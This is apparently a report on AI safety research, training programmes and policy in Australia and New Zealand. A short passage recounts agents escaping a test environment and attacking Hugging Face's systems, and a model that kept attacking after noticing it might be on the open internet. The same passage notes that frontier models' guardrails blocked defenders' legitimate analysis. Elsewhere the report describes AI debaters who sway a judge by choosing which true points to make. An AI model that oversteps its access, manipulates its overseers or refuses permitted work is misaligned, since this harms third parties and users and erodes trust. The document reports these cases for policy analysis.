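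The second claim now looks overstated. Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran the first test of whether the theory's measurements agree with what the parts of a pretrained language model do. They used Pythia-1B, a small open model with 154 saved versions from different points in its training, and studied how it closes nested brackets in the right order, as in ( [ ] ), a task with a known solution. They interfered with parts of the model, watched its predictions change, and so identified a five-stage circuit that matches the brackets. Then they measured the shape of the loss around each of the model's 144 components and checked whether it changed when the component's importance to the task changed.

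Changes in steepness partly tracked changes in importance. The median rank correlation between them was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but much of this came from a trend across the whole model. A count of the directions in which the data constrain a component, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to each component, but it did not track the further growth of components already in the circuit.

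They also found a fault in the standard way of estimating the coefficient, which is to sample parameter values near the trained ones and average the rise in loss. At its usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples fell outside the neighbourhood being measured. When the samples were kept close enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the sampler's starting assumptions.

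Timaeus's techniques run on large models, but a test casts doubt on what some of the numbers mean. The test covered a single task and a model that predicted only 59.5% of closing brackets correctly, so better models may still give better estimates. A developer might eventually use such measurements to notice a change during training. Ji and colleagues point out that the geometry alone cannot identify which computation has changed, so the developer would need other methods to learn whether the change was dangerous.

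### Oversight and authority: CSIRO's research

Murfet is a founder of Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute formed in 2026. Resolution acknowledges in its founding announcement that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for. It hopes that behaviour can be determined with help from scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people or weaker models judge the work of a more capable system.

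In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. CSIRO's Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can influence the judge in other ways even when the verdict is correct, because they choose which true points to make and how to frame them. A judge might rightly conclude that a medicine is safe but also think better of its manufacturer than it deserves. The argument is theoretical, so it shows that such influence is possible but not how often real models would attempt it. The possibility is still a problem for Resolution's plans, since its research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate.

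Zhu's article on the gym booking discusses alignment through recent accidents. During an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026, agents broke out of their testing environment, guessed that another company, Hugging Face, might have the answers to their test problems, and attacked its systems. In a separate case, Anthropic told agents that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly given them access to real systems. One model noticed evidence that it might be on the open internet and kept attacking.

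Zhu writes that more rules would help, but that nobody can foresee every route a capable agent might find, and that even a clear rule works only if the agent understands when it applies. A rule against attacking real systems would not have stopped a model that thought the systems might be part of an exercise.

Zhu concludes that alignment cannot depend on making one AI perfectly trustworthy, and asks how much judgement should come from the model and how much from a separate supervisory system. This resembles Gradient's advice to control an agent's actions, but Zhu also asks whether the supervision should be controlled by the model's maker or by the organisation or country responsible for the consequences. The answer matters a good deal for Australia, which imports nearly all its frontier models. For example, a hospital that could set its own limits on a foreign agent would depend less on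 the developer's training.

A separate supervisor could fail in the same way as the agent. When Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to analyse the attack, the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. A supervisor would need current information about who is asking and what that person is entitled to do, and someone has to supply it. Otherwise the supervisor will block legitimate work, and staff will look for ways around it.

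The AI Safety Institute supports alignment research at CSIRO, but the Australian Government's July 2026 statement of safety priorities gives no budget or research questions for that work. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre has also published an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, with guidance on reducing these risks.

### Normative competence and the politics of agents

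Zhu's question about who should control an agent belongs to political philosophy, the field of Lazar's Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab. The lab opened at the Australian National University (ANU) in 2022 and combines philosophical argument with technical tests of language models.

One of its projects concerns normative competence, the ability to see what counts for or against an action and to behave accordingly. A competent agent at the gym would have recognised, without being given a rule, that the place belonged to somebody else and that this was a reason not to take it.

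A simple way to test a model's ethics is to describe a dilemma and mark the model's verdict right or wrong. In a January 2026 paper, Aaron Snoswell, Daniel Kilov and Lazar argued that testers should also assess the quality of the model's moral reasoning. A month later, Kilov, Lazar and others presented a paper that identified three limitations in existing tests and proposed scoring several aspects of moral competence.

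Testing only a model's verdicts can miss the kind of problem seen in the gym agent case. A model might correctly answer that it is wrong to cancel a stranger's booking, yet fail to recognise that a database entry keeping its user out of a class represents a stranger's booking. Better tests of reasoning would close only part of this gap, because a model could reason well in a test and still act differently when deployed.

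Philosophers also disagree about whose interests an agent should weigh, and how. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Lazar, propose a contractualist answer, in which AI systems follow agreements that people with different interests would endorse. This works well for the waitlist, because every member could accept a first-come, first-served rule and hardly anyone would accept one that let other people's agents delete their bookings.

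It works less well where people disagree deeply, for example about whether an agent should help a terminally ill person to die. Kilov and Nick Schuster argued in 2025 that persistent moral disagreement makes it hard to justify or implement any particular choice of values for AI. A company that releases a model still has to make that choice, even if it chooses to let users decide.

Lazar's work on governing AI agents starts with the power of the companies that supply them. In a 2025 paper, Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Lazar warned that if dominant platforms control people's agents, surveillance will increase and switching to a competitor will become harder. They want "agent advocates" that answer to their users. When shopping, an advocate would look for the best price anywhere, whereas a platform's agent might favour the platform's own sellers.

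The gym booking is a difficult case for this proposal because a fiercely loyal agent is the kind most likely to take a stranger's place. Lazar and his co-authors suggest a remedy in another paper. According to the summary in Johns Hopkins University's *Seth Lazar*, they argue that changing agents' behaviour directly is useful but not enough, and that external protocols and systems must also shape how agents interact. The gym could require every agent to identify its user, and could reject any attempt to change someone else's booking. These rules would protect the stranger even from an agent with no moral competence, but only at gyms that adopted them.

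Lazar's later work also spans the division between present harms and catastrophic risk. In 2023 he and two co-authors criticised the attention AI executives were giving to extinction. By 2024 he was lecturing on catastrophic AI risk, and in 2025 he and Tim Dubber, a doctoral student at the lab, argued that autonomous military cyber agents could credibly cause a catastrophe by attacking critical infrastructure. The two positions are consistent because this danger comes from how governments choose to use AI and doesn't depend on AI escaping control.

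Some of this research receives funding from the companies it discusses. MINT Lab's Seth Lazar lists Google, OpenAI and Insurance Australia Group among his funders at ANU, alongside the Australian Research Council and two philanthropic organisations. He also spent six months as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. A platform company would be unlikely to commission the paper on agent advocates, which suggests that funders don't dictate his conclusions. They could still influence which questions he has the staff to pursue.

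### Departures for Berkeley and Washington

Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile on the website of MATS, an American research training programme. He gave up a tenured post to do so. A year later Timaeus had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. Resolution will have its main office in Berkeley, with some researchers working remotely from Melbourne and elsewhere.

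Lazar is now a professor at Johns Hopkins University's School of Government and Policy in Washington. Southwood (2026), in *Thursday Seminar, June 11th*, invited ANU's philosophers to a farewell for Lazar after his 15 years at the university. The date of the lab's move is less clear. Its website gives January 2025 but still lists Lazar as a professor at ANU as well. The lab keeps some links to Australia through its affiliates, who include Kimberlee Weatherall and the Gradient Institute's chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano.

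Two departures are too few to show a trend, and Zhu, for one, is still at CSIRO. But Resolution's reasons for building one large organisation explain why a mathematician might leave a university to join it. Resolution expects to spend heavily on AI models that do part of the research, and thinks frontier developers may refuse to share their best models with groups that lack strong security. It also wants researchers from different fields to talk every day, because if superintelligence is a few years away, groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only a few times before it arrives.

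Resolution calls its research directions bets, "all of which could fail", and is not confident that automated research will work in time. It argues for theoretical research on the grounds that companies' current methods are reactive and give little insight into when they will stop working. This is a good reason to fund some theoretical research, but it isn't evidence that Resolution's will succeed.

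### Money, staff and doctoral students

The available figures show how small these groups have been, and how much larger Resolution hopes to be.

| Group | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus at its founding, October 2023 | 4 | US$145,000 |
| Timaeus in early 2025 | 8, with plans for up to 12 | About US$2.5 million for the year |
| Resolution's targets | 40–80 full-time staff within two years | US$100–150 million at first |
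| MINT Lab in 2026 | 13, including 5 doctoral students, plus 10 visitors | No total published on its website |

Timaeus published the figures for its first two years. Timaeus's 2025 funding was roughly half the average annual budget of Australia's AI Safety Institute. Resolution's first fundraising target is more than four times what the Institute will receive over four years. The table cannot be used as a national total because it leaves out CSIRO's staff, the University of Queensland group that surveys opinion on AI risk, and most university grants, and it includes people who work overseas. MINT Lab's team list does not show which university each of its doctoral students attends.

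The departures may affect students more than the research itself. Resolution intends to publish openly by default, so Australians will be able to read its results wherever its staff live. But a doctoral student needs a supervisor for three or four years and a university to award the degree. In 2023 Timaeus planned to pilot a University of Melbourne course called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety". Resolution, by contrast, plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who need substantial mentoring, and admits that this could reduce opportunities for early-career researchers.

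Britain's £30 million Alignment Project is one model for supporting researchers who stay in universities. It awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, and UK AISI can also provide computing power and advice from its experts. At about two Australian dollars to the pound, the programme is worth twice the Australian Institute's four-year budget, but a much smaller scheme could afford the smallest grants. £50,000 would pay for nearly three years of a doctoral scholarship if the scholarship costs A$35,000 a year.

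Scholarships would not give students access to unreleased frontier models, which developers are unlikely to share with a university department. The Institute might be able to help, but it would first have to persuade developers that its partners could keep the models secure.

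## Local communities and training programmes

Universities can supervise only a few doctoral students in AI safety. A software engineer in Brisbane who is increasingly worried about AI, but has a job and a mortgage, needs another way into the field. She may not know anyone there who works on the subject, whereas in San Francisco or London she could easily meet staff from the field's main employers informally.

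Local communities can give newcomers to AI safety some of what they would otherwise have to move to get. Newcomers get introductions at meetups and learn in reading groups which problems researchers take seriously. Supervised projects give them work to show employers, and shared offices let them sit near people who can answer their questions. Organisers who have seen their work can also write them references, which matter for people who have never had a job in the field.

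Field-building, such as a coding course, increases the number and skill of the people who work on a problem, while advocacy, such as a petition for an AI treaty, tries to change what a government or company does. Many groups do both. AI Safety Melbourne, for example, runs social dinners and hackathons and also writes submissions to government. The two should be judged differently, because a course succeeds if its students later do useful work, even if it has no influence on government.

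### Meetups, desks and city groups

The region's main field-building organisation is AI Safety Australia and New Zealand (AIS ANZ). Its founders, Yanni Kyriacos and Chris Leong, ran it in their spare time until May 2024, when a grant let Kyriacos work on it full-time. In *Year 2 Funding Proposal*, Kyriacos reports holding about 45 career advice calls over the next ten months and says more than 350 people attended meetups in six cities in that time.

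According to the proposal, the meetups cost no more than US$6 per "connection", based on US$3,600 of spending and more than 700 connections. That is cheap, but the value of a connection depends on what results from it, and the proposal gives few examples of results. The clearest come from online sessions with hiring managers. One session helped a candidate reach a work trial, and another contributed to more than 65 applications from the region to a legal research organisation.

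Kyriacos warned in the same document that AIS ANZ would have to rely on volunteers unless it raised US$121,070. Kyriacos has since left to run a training programme, but AIS ANZ is still active. In 2026 it held New Zealand's first AI safety conference, in Christchurch, which included lectures on cyber security and bioterrorism and sessions planned by the participants (AI Safety ANZ's *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026* (2026)). It also organised an online panel to help people write to the joint parliamentary committee on AI.

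AIS ANZ opened a shared office, the Sydney AI Safety Hub, in March 2025. Kyriacos's *Bridge funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)* lists the price of eight desks at the University of Sydney as US$31,002 a year, or about US$3,900 each. Ryan Kidd, an Australian who helps lead the American training programme MATS, paid for the first two months. He thought shared offices had a good record, since the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research had both developed in them, but he wasn't sure Sydney had enough strong researchers to fill one.

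By 2026 the Sydney AI Safety Space, which Hunter Jay directs, was offering free desks in the suburb of Chippendale. According to its event page, *Sydney Watch Party* (2026), 26 people attended a screening of the AIS ANZ panel.

Other city groups are mostly small. Perth AI Safety Meetup has 29 members. At the Auckland AI I Society Discussion Group, people choose from a list of readings, spend about five minutes each explaining what they learned, and then debate it. The group lists no upcoming events. Christchurch has the most active community in New Zealand. In *Launch New Zealand's first AI safety co-working space/events hub*, Emma Humphrey reports that a group on AI risk and ethics there passed 500 members in nine months and that 80 people came to the conference she organised. Attendance is the better guide to how active the community is, since joining an online group takes one click. Humphrey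 is seeking NZ$31,800 to rent an office for a year, and her appeal has no bids.

University groups bring in people earlier in their careers. Zac Broeren, for example, was president of the effective altruism group at the University of Melbourne, then took a local technical course and now helps run it. Student groups are less useful to mid-career engineers. *Start an AIS safety field building organization*, a guide for organisers, encourages experienced professionals to start city and national groups because such organisers attract others with similar experience.

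### PauseAI

PauseAI campaigns internationally for a treaty to pause the development of frontier AI until global safeguards exist. Its Australian chapter has very few people and does almost entirely advocacy. Its newsletter reached 70 subscribers in January 2026. Volunteers have protested in Melbourne, put up posters in Canberra and questioned politicians at public events. According to the chapter's log, which runs to April 2026, one volunteer asked Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, whether predictions of existential risk meant AI development needed red lines, and he said yes.

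In September 2025 the chapter petitioned the House of Representatives for compulsory safety evaluations of frontier models and for Australia to promote a pause treaty. The petition collected 168 signatures in 30 days, and the industry minister declined to commit to either request. The chapter had more success with individual politicians. PauseAI credits its volunteers' emails and a question at a public meeting with persuading five of them to sign a statement against building superintelligence before it is safe and has public support. That is plausible, although politicians risk little by signing such a statement. The log also lists the AI Safety Institute, one of the chapter's three policy goals, as a success, but much larger groups had asked for it too.

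### The Australian AI Safety Forum

The Australian AI Safety Forum, the field's largest regular gathering in Australia, has met twice at the University of Sydney, in November 2024 and July 2026. Its organisers wanted to "catalyse an Australian community" and gave priority to people who lived in Australia or had ties to it, according to *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (2024). About 90 people attended the first forum. Between the two forums, researchers and practitioners proposed and voted on sessions at a one-day "unconference" in Melbourne (*AI Safety Unconference Melbourne 2025* (2025)).

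The government has taken part in the forums from the start. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (2024) records that a deputy secretary of the industry department opened the 2024 forum. The department sponsored the second forum, where Andrew Charlton gave his speech on frontier risks and Kate Conroy set out her plans for the Institute. The Australian Government's events listing, *AI Safety Forum 2026* (2026), names the government as host and gives a ticket price of A$595. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* (2026) instead calls the department a sponsor and says the views expressed are not necessarily the government's.

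A sponsor can influence who speaks and what they feel free to criticise. People at the forum did criticise the government, and Weatherall reported strong support there for a significantly larger Institute budget. But the department would receive that money, so this criticism was easy for it to accept.

*Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum* (2026), by a software engineer who attended, describes the talks. Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, had measured the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. Among frontier models released since 2024, that length has doubled about every six months. GPT-5.5 solved 80.7% of the tasks with a limit of two million tokens (the units of text a model processes). When the researchers retried the failures with up to 50 million, the total rose to 92.4%. Some of the gain came from the second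 attempt, but the result supports the British warning that tests with low token limits understate what a model can do.

The engineer left with practical ideas, such as testing AI agents on a company's own workflows and restricting what the agents can access. Field-builders seldom count people like this engineer, who learn something and stay in their jobs, but such people may decide how their employers use AI.

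Sydney hosts NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, from 6 December 2026 (AIhub's *Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026)). The Gradient Institute and the research group FAR.AI are holding an event on testing frontier models that week, so an engineer from Brisbane can meet international researchers after a short domestic flight.

### How TARA works

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a part-time course in the programming skills that alignment and testing jobs require. AIS ANZ ran the pilot in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. The organisers took their material from ARENA, a five-week full-time course in Britain, and covered about one ARENA day each week. The whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so they taught only parts of it and left out reinforcement learning. *Announcing TARA*, the call for applications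 for early 2026, lists reinforcement learning in the curriculum, along with the architecture of language models, methods for studying their internal workings, and evaluations.

Gardner-Challis and Castaing, in *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, describe the pilot's 14 weeks:

- Each Saturday from 9.30 am to 5 pm, participants heard an hour's lecture and then wrote code in pairs, with a new partner every week.
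- A teaching assistant helped both cities remotely.
- Participants studied alone for nearly three and a half hours in a typical week.
- In the last three weeks each worked on a project, such as adding a test to a public collection of AI evaluations or studying how a model plans.

The organisers accepted 21 of 46 applicants without interviews, and 19 (90%) finished, which required attending at least ten Saturdays and presenting a project. Participants paid a deposit of A$150 and got A$165 back if they finished. They changed partners every week, which helped them meet each other but sometimes paired a strong programmer with a weak one. Some participants felt this held them back.

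The pilot cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant. This excludes the organisers' time, which other grants or volunteers covered, and the venues were free. Kyriacos proposed a salary of A$150,000 a year for running AIS ANZ. Paying one organiser at that rate for three months would have raised the cost to about A$2,700 per participant, which is still modest for 14 weeks of technical training.

TARA has grown quickly since. It now runs twice a year, according to *Getting into AI Safety*. By its last call for applications to the first round of 2026, it had accepted about 75 people in six Asia-Pacific cities (Kyriacos, in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*). For the second round it sought applicants in 12 cities, including Auckland, and offered teachers A$80 an hour.

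### Does local training work?

The case for TARA is that able people live in Australia and New Zealand, many of them cannot easily move, a part-time course can reach them, and participants then do useful work. The evidence is weaker for the later claims.

Australia has able people. In a comment on the original grant application (Kyriacos, *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*), Kidd wrote that MATS had accepted about 12 Australians, roughly 4% of its alumni, and that they "did great". Australia has about 0.3% of the world's population but nearly 6% of the population of the main rich English-speaking countries, and by the second measure 4% is respectable but not exceptional. Kidd knows the applicants well, but he also advises AIS ANZ and funded the TARA pilot. The pilot is weak evidence of unusual talent because it accepted almost half of its applicants and did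 not test their coding.

Work and family commitments are a bigger obstacle to moving than visas. Kidd pointed out that Australians can get British and American work visas relatively easily. However, few employers will give an engineer five weeks off for a course overseas, and a parent may be unable to go even with leave. AIS ANZ based TARA partly on interviews and a survey of 21 promising technical people in the region, and designed it to address five of their ten biggest barriers. The survey could not show how common those barriers are, because AIS ANZ chose the respondents and was unlikely to have included anyone who had already emigrated.

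The pilot provides its best evidence for the claim that a Saturday course can reach such people and keep them. Full-time professionals made up 45% of the participants, and almost everyone stayed to the end. Participants put their average chance of finishing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8%. If these estimates are accurate, about eight of the 19 would have finished without TARA, so the course produced about 11 extra completions. The true number could be higher, because people tend to overestimate their self-discipline. It could also be lower, because TARA's version is shorter than the full curriculum and so easier to finish alone, and because grateful participants may have understated their chances of finishing without the course.

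Some of the programme's publicity is written less carefully than its report. Gardner-Challis and Castaing found that 15 of 19 participants (79%) were more motivated to work in AI safety afterwards, but the 2026 call puts the figure at 89%. The call also says 94% would recommend the course, which looks like a misreading of an average score of 9.43 out of 10.

In a follow-up after six months, 29% of participants had won places on further competitive programmes, 29% had moved into AI safety roles, and two projects had led to published research. The source for these percentages does not give the number of people behind them or how far the two groups overlap. After a year, nine of the 15 graduates TARA tracked had found a fellowship or a role, according to *One week left* (2026), a recruitment notice for teachers.

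Nine out of 15 is 60%, but that leaves out four graduates. The rate across all 19 would be 47% if none of the four had found a role or fellowship, and 68% if all had. Even without that gap, a sample of 15 is compatible with a long-run success rate from about 36% to 80%. The original target was for more than half to move into AI safety roles within a year. The published figure cannot show whether TARA met it, because it also counts fellowships, many of which are further training.

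A larger problem is that nobody knows what the participants would have done without the course. People who give up 14 Saturdays to study AI safety already want to work in it, and some would have found a way in anyway. TARA could learn something by tracking the 25 people it turned down, although they were presumably weaker candidates. It would be fairer to choose by lottery among applicants near the cut-off, then follow those admitted and those turned down for a year. Reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60% would take about 100 people in each group, which means several rounds at TARA's present size.

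Even if many graduates found jobs, that would not show that they make AI safer. Kidd worried that people trained in machine learning might go on to make AI more capable instead, and advised choosing applicants for their values as well as their skills. TARA's published results do not include how many graduates took jobs advancing AI capabilities.

### Training people to leave

Critics can also object that local programmes mainly prepare people to emigrate. Gardner-Challis and Castaing think TARA could train more than 1,000 people a year across all its locations, while the Institute's budget would pay for perhaps 30 specialists. Humphrey lists the lack of local jobs among the main obstacles in New Zealand. Kyriacos told funders that TARA would help to staff an Australian institute, but Kidd considered easy emigration to London and San Francisco an advantage of the programme. Both aims are reasonable,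 though success at one can hinder the other.

The usual reply is that those who leave still contribute. A better method for detecting deception in a model protects Australians wherever its inventor lives, and emigrants often keep helping from abroad. Kidd earned a doctorate in Queensland before helping lead MATS, and later paid for the TARA pilot and the first desks in Sydney. Nelson Gardner-Challis, who co-organised the pilot, later joined a research programme at LASR Labs in London and still advises TARA.

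This reply should satisfy a philanthropist who wants to reduce AI risk anywhere in the world. It is less persuasive to an Australian minister, because the planned regulator and the Institute will need people in Australia who can examine a model or question a company's account of an accident. Some emigrants may return with experience they could not have gained in Australia, but only if there are jobs for them. TARA's outcome figures do not yet include where its graduates work, and publishing this could help settle the matter.

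## New Zealand's light-touch approach

New Zealand has no national AI safety institute and no AI-specific law. The National-led government has concentrated on persuading businesses to use more AI, a policy that ministers call light-touch.

### What ministers mean by "light-touch"

Policy work began under the previous Labour government. New Zealand Cabinet's *Additional Item* (2023) records that in July 2023 ministers asked officials to plan AI work across departments. National took office later that year, and in June 2024 Judith Collins, then the science and technology minister, took a proposal to a cabinet committee. Her paper, *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), calls for a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach".

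Under this approach, existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights apply to AI. Ministers consider new rules only to "unlock innovation or address acute risks". Even then, they prefer to update an existing law or use guidance, industry codes or technical standards rather than pass an AI Act. Collins did not define an acute risk, and the paper included no new funding.

The government's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* followed in July 2025. In it, the government repeats its light-touch approach and promises businesses stable policy. On the same day, MBIE released voluntary guidance, which it describes as advice on managing risks such as cyber security, privacy and intellectual property. According to Fonseka's *Shane Reti defends Government AI strategy*, critics wanted targets and funding, but the new minister, Shane Reti, replied that the strategy was "never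 going to be an investment plan" and that the government had started from a "baseline of zero".

The main challenge came on 1 September 2025 in an open letter to Prime Minister Christopher Luxon and opposition leader Chris Hipkins. The letter was from Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington; his business partner, Chris McGavin; and Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury. According to the campaign's sign-up form, *Endorsement of NZ's AI Experts Call for Bipartisan AI Regulation*, they asked the two main parties to agree on "risk management-based" regulation and a national oversight body.

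Both sides therefore favour regulation based on risk, but they disagree about when it should start. In the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, McGavin contrasted a spell checker with facial recognition. The letter's approach would rank such uses in advance and put duties on the riskier one before anyone was harmed. The government would apply existing law to both and consider new rules if facial recognition caused a problem the law could not handle.

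### Adopting AI instead of building it

The government's first premise is that New Zealand will use AI models made elsewhere. MBIE points out that a foundation model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and argues that New Zealanders should instead become "sophisticated adopters" who apply foreign models to farming, health care and other local needs.

Some of the government's critics accept this. Ali Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University who signed the letter, told the Science Media Centre that New Zealand doesn't need a "home-grown 'AI Act'" to govern how multinational companies develop models. He wants New Zealand to coordinate rules on how people use AI within the country.

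But a country that uses AI without building it is still exposed to its failures. Tom Barraclough, founder of the New Zealand think tank Brainbox Institute, pointed out that computers run the country's hospitals, infrastructure and banks. He said this dependence creates "a huge amount of risk" from AI that is good at operating computers (Manhire, 2026, *What could NZ do better as the clouds of AI apocalypse circle*). He thought a "Kiwi GPT" was unrealistic, but asked whether New Zealand had enough computers onshore to keep AI services running if its internet cables were cut.

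The premise is also becoming less accurate. The government's investment agency is courting foreign companies to build data centres, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026), and a large one in Southland has approval. Hosting these centres would give New Zealand some of the bargaining power that Anthony Albanese claimed for Australia. So far, New Zealand's politicians have mainly demanded that the centres supply their own electricity, whereas Australia plans to put safety duties in the same law as its data centre rules.

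### Is low uptake the larger danger?

The second premise is that New Zealand has more to lose from using AI too little than from regulating it too little. The strategy cites a Microsoft estimate that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038, or more than 15% of gross domestic product. Relative to the size of the economy, that is over three times the gain Australia's Productivity Commission expected from AI over a decade. Microsoft sells AI, and the two estimates use different methods and cover different periods, so the larger one is a poor basis for deciding how much risk to accept.

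MBIE also cites surveys in which 68% of small and medium-sized businesses in New Zealand had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, while 38% of those in Australia did not plan to adopt it. The survey questions differ, so the true gap may be smaller. Strict regulation cannot explain the gap, because New Zealand had no AI law, while Australia was still considering mandatory guardrails when it published its figure. The share of larger New Zealand firms using AI rose from 48% to 67% in one year before the strategy existed.

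More recent figures suggest that low uptake may no longer be the problem. The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* (2025) reported an AI Forum estimate that 82–87% of businesses regularly use AI. The Forum, the industry's main association, has an interest in showing that AI is popular, and occasional use of a chatbot differs from reorganising a business around AI. Even so, the government can no longer assume that most firms are avoiding AI.

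Collins's paper attributes slow uptake partly to mistrust. It cites a 2023 survey in which more than 66% of New Zealanders were extremely or very concerned that AI might be used maliciously, go unregulated or cause unintended harm. It also cites a survey by the accounting software company Xero in which 78% of small businesses worried that AI was outpacing regulation. The Spinoff noted that New Zealand is among the countries that trust AI least in international surveys.

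The government hopes to raise trust with guidance and visible support for AI. McGavin thinks the lack of clear rules has "likely stifled innovation more than promoted it". Xero's result fits his view at least as well as the government's, because those businesses were worried about regulation falling behind. Neither side has measured whether an AI law would increase uptake.

### Does existing law cover the harms?

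The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy regulators seek to work together to address AI issues* explains that New Zealand's privacy law already applies to AI because it is technology-neutral. The government's third premise is that existing law also covers most other harms, and that ministers can update the law when they find a gap. The approach has some academic support. The University of Auckland's *Now’s our chance to lead on AI regulation* (2025) calls it a "measured path" and notes complaints that the European Union's AI Act produces more paperwork than protection.

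The letter's authors and their allies reply with specific gaps:

- Deepfake abuse: the offence of making an intimate recording requires the victim to be somewhere she can reasonably expect privacy. Mudgway told the Science Media Centre that a deepfake involves no such place, because the scene never happened.
- Unexplained decisions: people can ask for the reasons behind an official decision about them, for example on an accident compensation claim. Lensen warned that this right means little if an AI system made the decision and cannot explain it.
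- News: a bill to make search companies negotiate payment with local news publishers had reached its second reading. Knott said members of parliament had not recognised that AI summaries, which keep readers on Google, had changed what was at stake.

Parliament could amend each statute separately, so these examples don't show that New Zealand needs one large AI law. It has begun to do so for deepfakes. A bill by Laura McClure, a member of parliament for the free-market ACT party, passed its first reading in May 2026. But hers is a member's bill, which parliament debates only if it is drawn in a ballot. Parliament therefore took up one of the clearest gaps in the law by chance, when a systematic review of the gaps would be a better way to set priorities.

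According to Collins's paper, the Privacy Commissioner agreed in 2024 that New Zealand did not yet need an AI-specific law, but feared that the government's work would take too long. He wanted officials to quickly work out how existing laws applied to AI so they could see which needed strengthening. The government might have answered its critics better by doing this than by publishing another statement of principles.

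The approach is weakest on catastrophic risk. Collins's paper warns against regulating "speculated harms". National's technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, warned in October 2026 against regulating "hypothetical scenarios", according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). Simmonds called the strategy "proportionate to the risks that are there". A government can amend the law after seeing how a new kind of scam develops, but an amendment made after the first AI-assisted epidemic will come too late.

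Collins's paper links AI to national security work in the Prime Minister's department. The strategy discusses neither biological weapons nor loss of control over AI. It comes closest when it says that media coverage of AI often emphasises "dystopian scenarios", and it treats this emphasis as an obstacle to uptake.

### Following other countries' rules

The fourth premise is that a small state should be a "fast follower" that watches what works elsewhere and copies it. New Zealand has adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The principles cover subjects such as transparency, safety and accountability, but nobody enforces them, and MBIE says they require no regulation beyond existing law.

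Copying other countries' AI rules saves money and makes compliance easier for foreign companies. Lensen told The Spinoff that New Zealand could "copy their homework", meaning the European Union's or Australia's. But New Zealand would have to choose which rules to copy, and when. In September 2025 McGavin recommended Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails as a model. Australia shelved them three months later, so if New Zealand had quickly adopted them, it would have had a law that Australia never passed.

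A fast follower also needs people to track what other countries are doing. Knott said that safety institutes are becoming the main vehicle for international conversations about AI, and that New Zealand is "absent from some important international discussions" because it has no such institute. New Zealand does contribute to the OECD's work on AI governance, and Knott co-leads an international project on social media.

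At the AI summits, New Zealand did not endorse the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 or the Seoul Declaration in 2024, but it signed the ministers' statement at Seoul and the Paris statement of 2025. The ministers' statement recognised the dangers of biological weapons and loss of control, but the strategy New Zealand published 14 months later left them out. New Zealand does not belong to the international testing network.

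Membership need not cost much. If New Zealand spent as much per resident on an institute as Australia does, its budget would be about A$1.4 million a year, enough to employ four or five specialists but not to buy computing power. The team could not test frontier models thoroughly, but it could attend meetings, read other countries' results and warn local hospitals and banks. It could also test how models behave in te reo Māori, the Māori language, which no other country is likely to do.

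Ministers have been inconsistent about whether New Zealand should lead or follow on AI. When the strategy was released, Reti said the country could lead in developing responsible frameworks (Mace, 2025, *Govt’s ‘light touch’ AI strategy aims to boost private investment*). Simmonds later said National did not want to be "right out in the front". New Zealand has led on technology before. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on Christchurch mosques in 2019, New Zealand and France brought governments and companies together in the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments against terrorist content online. Barraclough thinks New Zealand could have a similarly outsized role in writing technical standards for AI.

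### Māori data sovereignty

Māori data sovereignty is the principle that Māori should govern data about their people, language, lands and culture. Its advocates point out that ordinary privacy law protects only identifiable individuals. A recording of an elder reciting a family's ancestry also concerns everyone descended from those ancestors. The elder may agree to let a company train a model on the recording, but others in the tribe have an interest in what happens to it.

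The Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and many Māori chiefs signed in 1840, gives this argument constitutional weight. The Māori text guarantees chiefs authority over their taonga, or treasures. MBIE acknowledges in the strategy that Māori communities regard traditional knowledge and Māori data as taonga. If they are right, the Treaty's guarantee covers the data, and the Crown has a duty to protect it that does not apply to data in general. In 2024, Collins accepted only that the Crown "may have" Treaty obligations arising from AI.

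The strategy warns that companies could train models on cultural knowledge without consent, and says officials are exploring ways to prevent misuse. But it never mentions the Treaty, an omission that an essay on interest.co.nz criticised. The essay also warned that systems designed and trained for other populations could worsen inequality if New Zealand used them in health care or justice without oversight.

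Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist at Victoria University who signed the open letter, told the Science Media Centre that Māori, as Treaty partners, should share in governing AI. He fears deepfakes of Māori leaders, false accounts of the Treaty and decisions based on incomplete health records. Collins was more optimistic after meeting the Data Iwi Leaders' Group, which represents tribes on data questions. She wrote that the danger for Māori was to be "left outside" the benefits.

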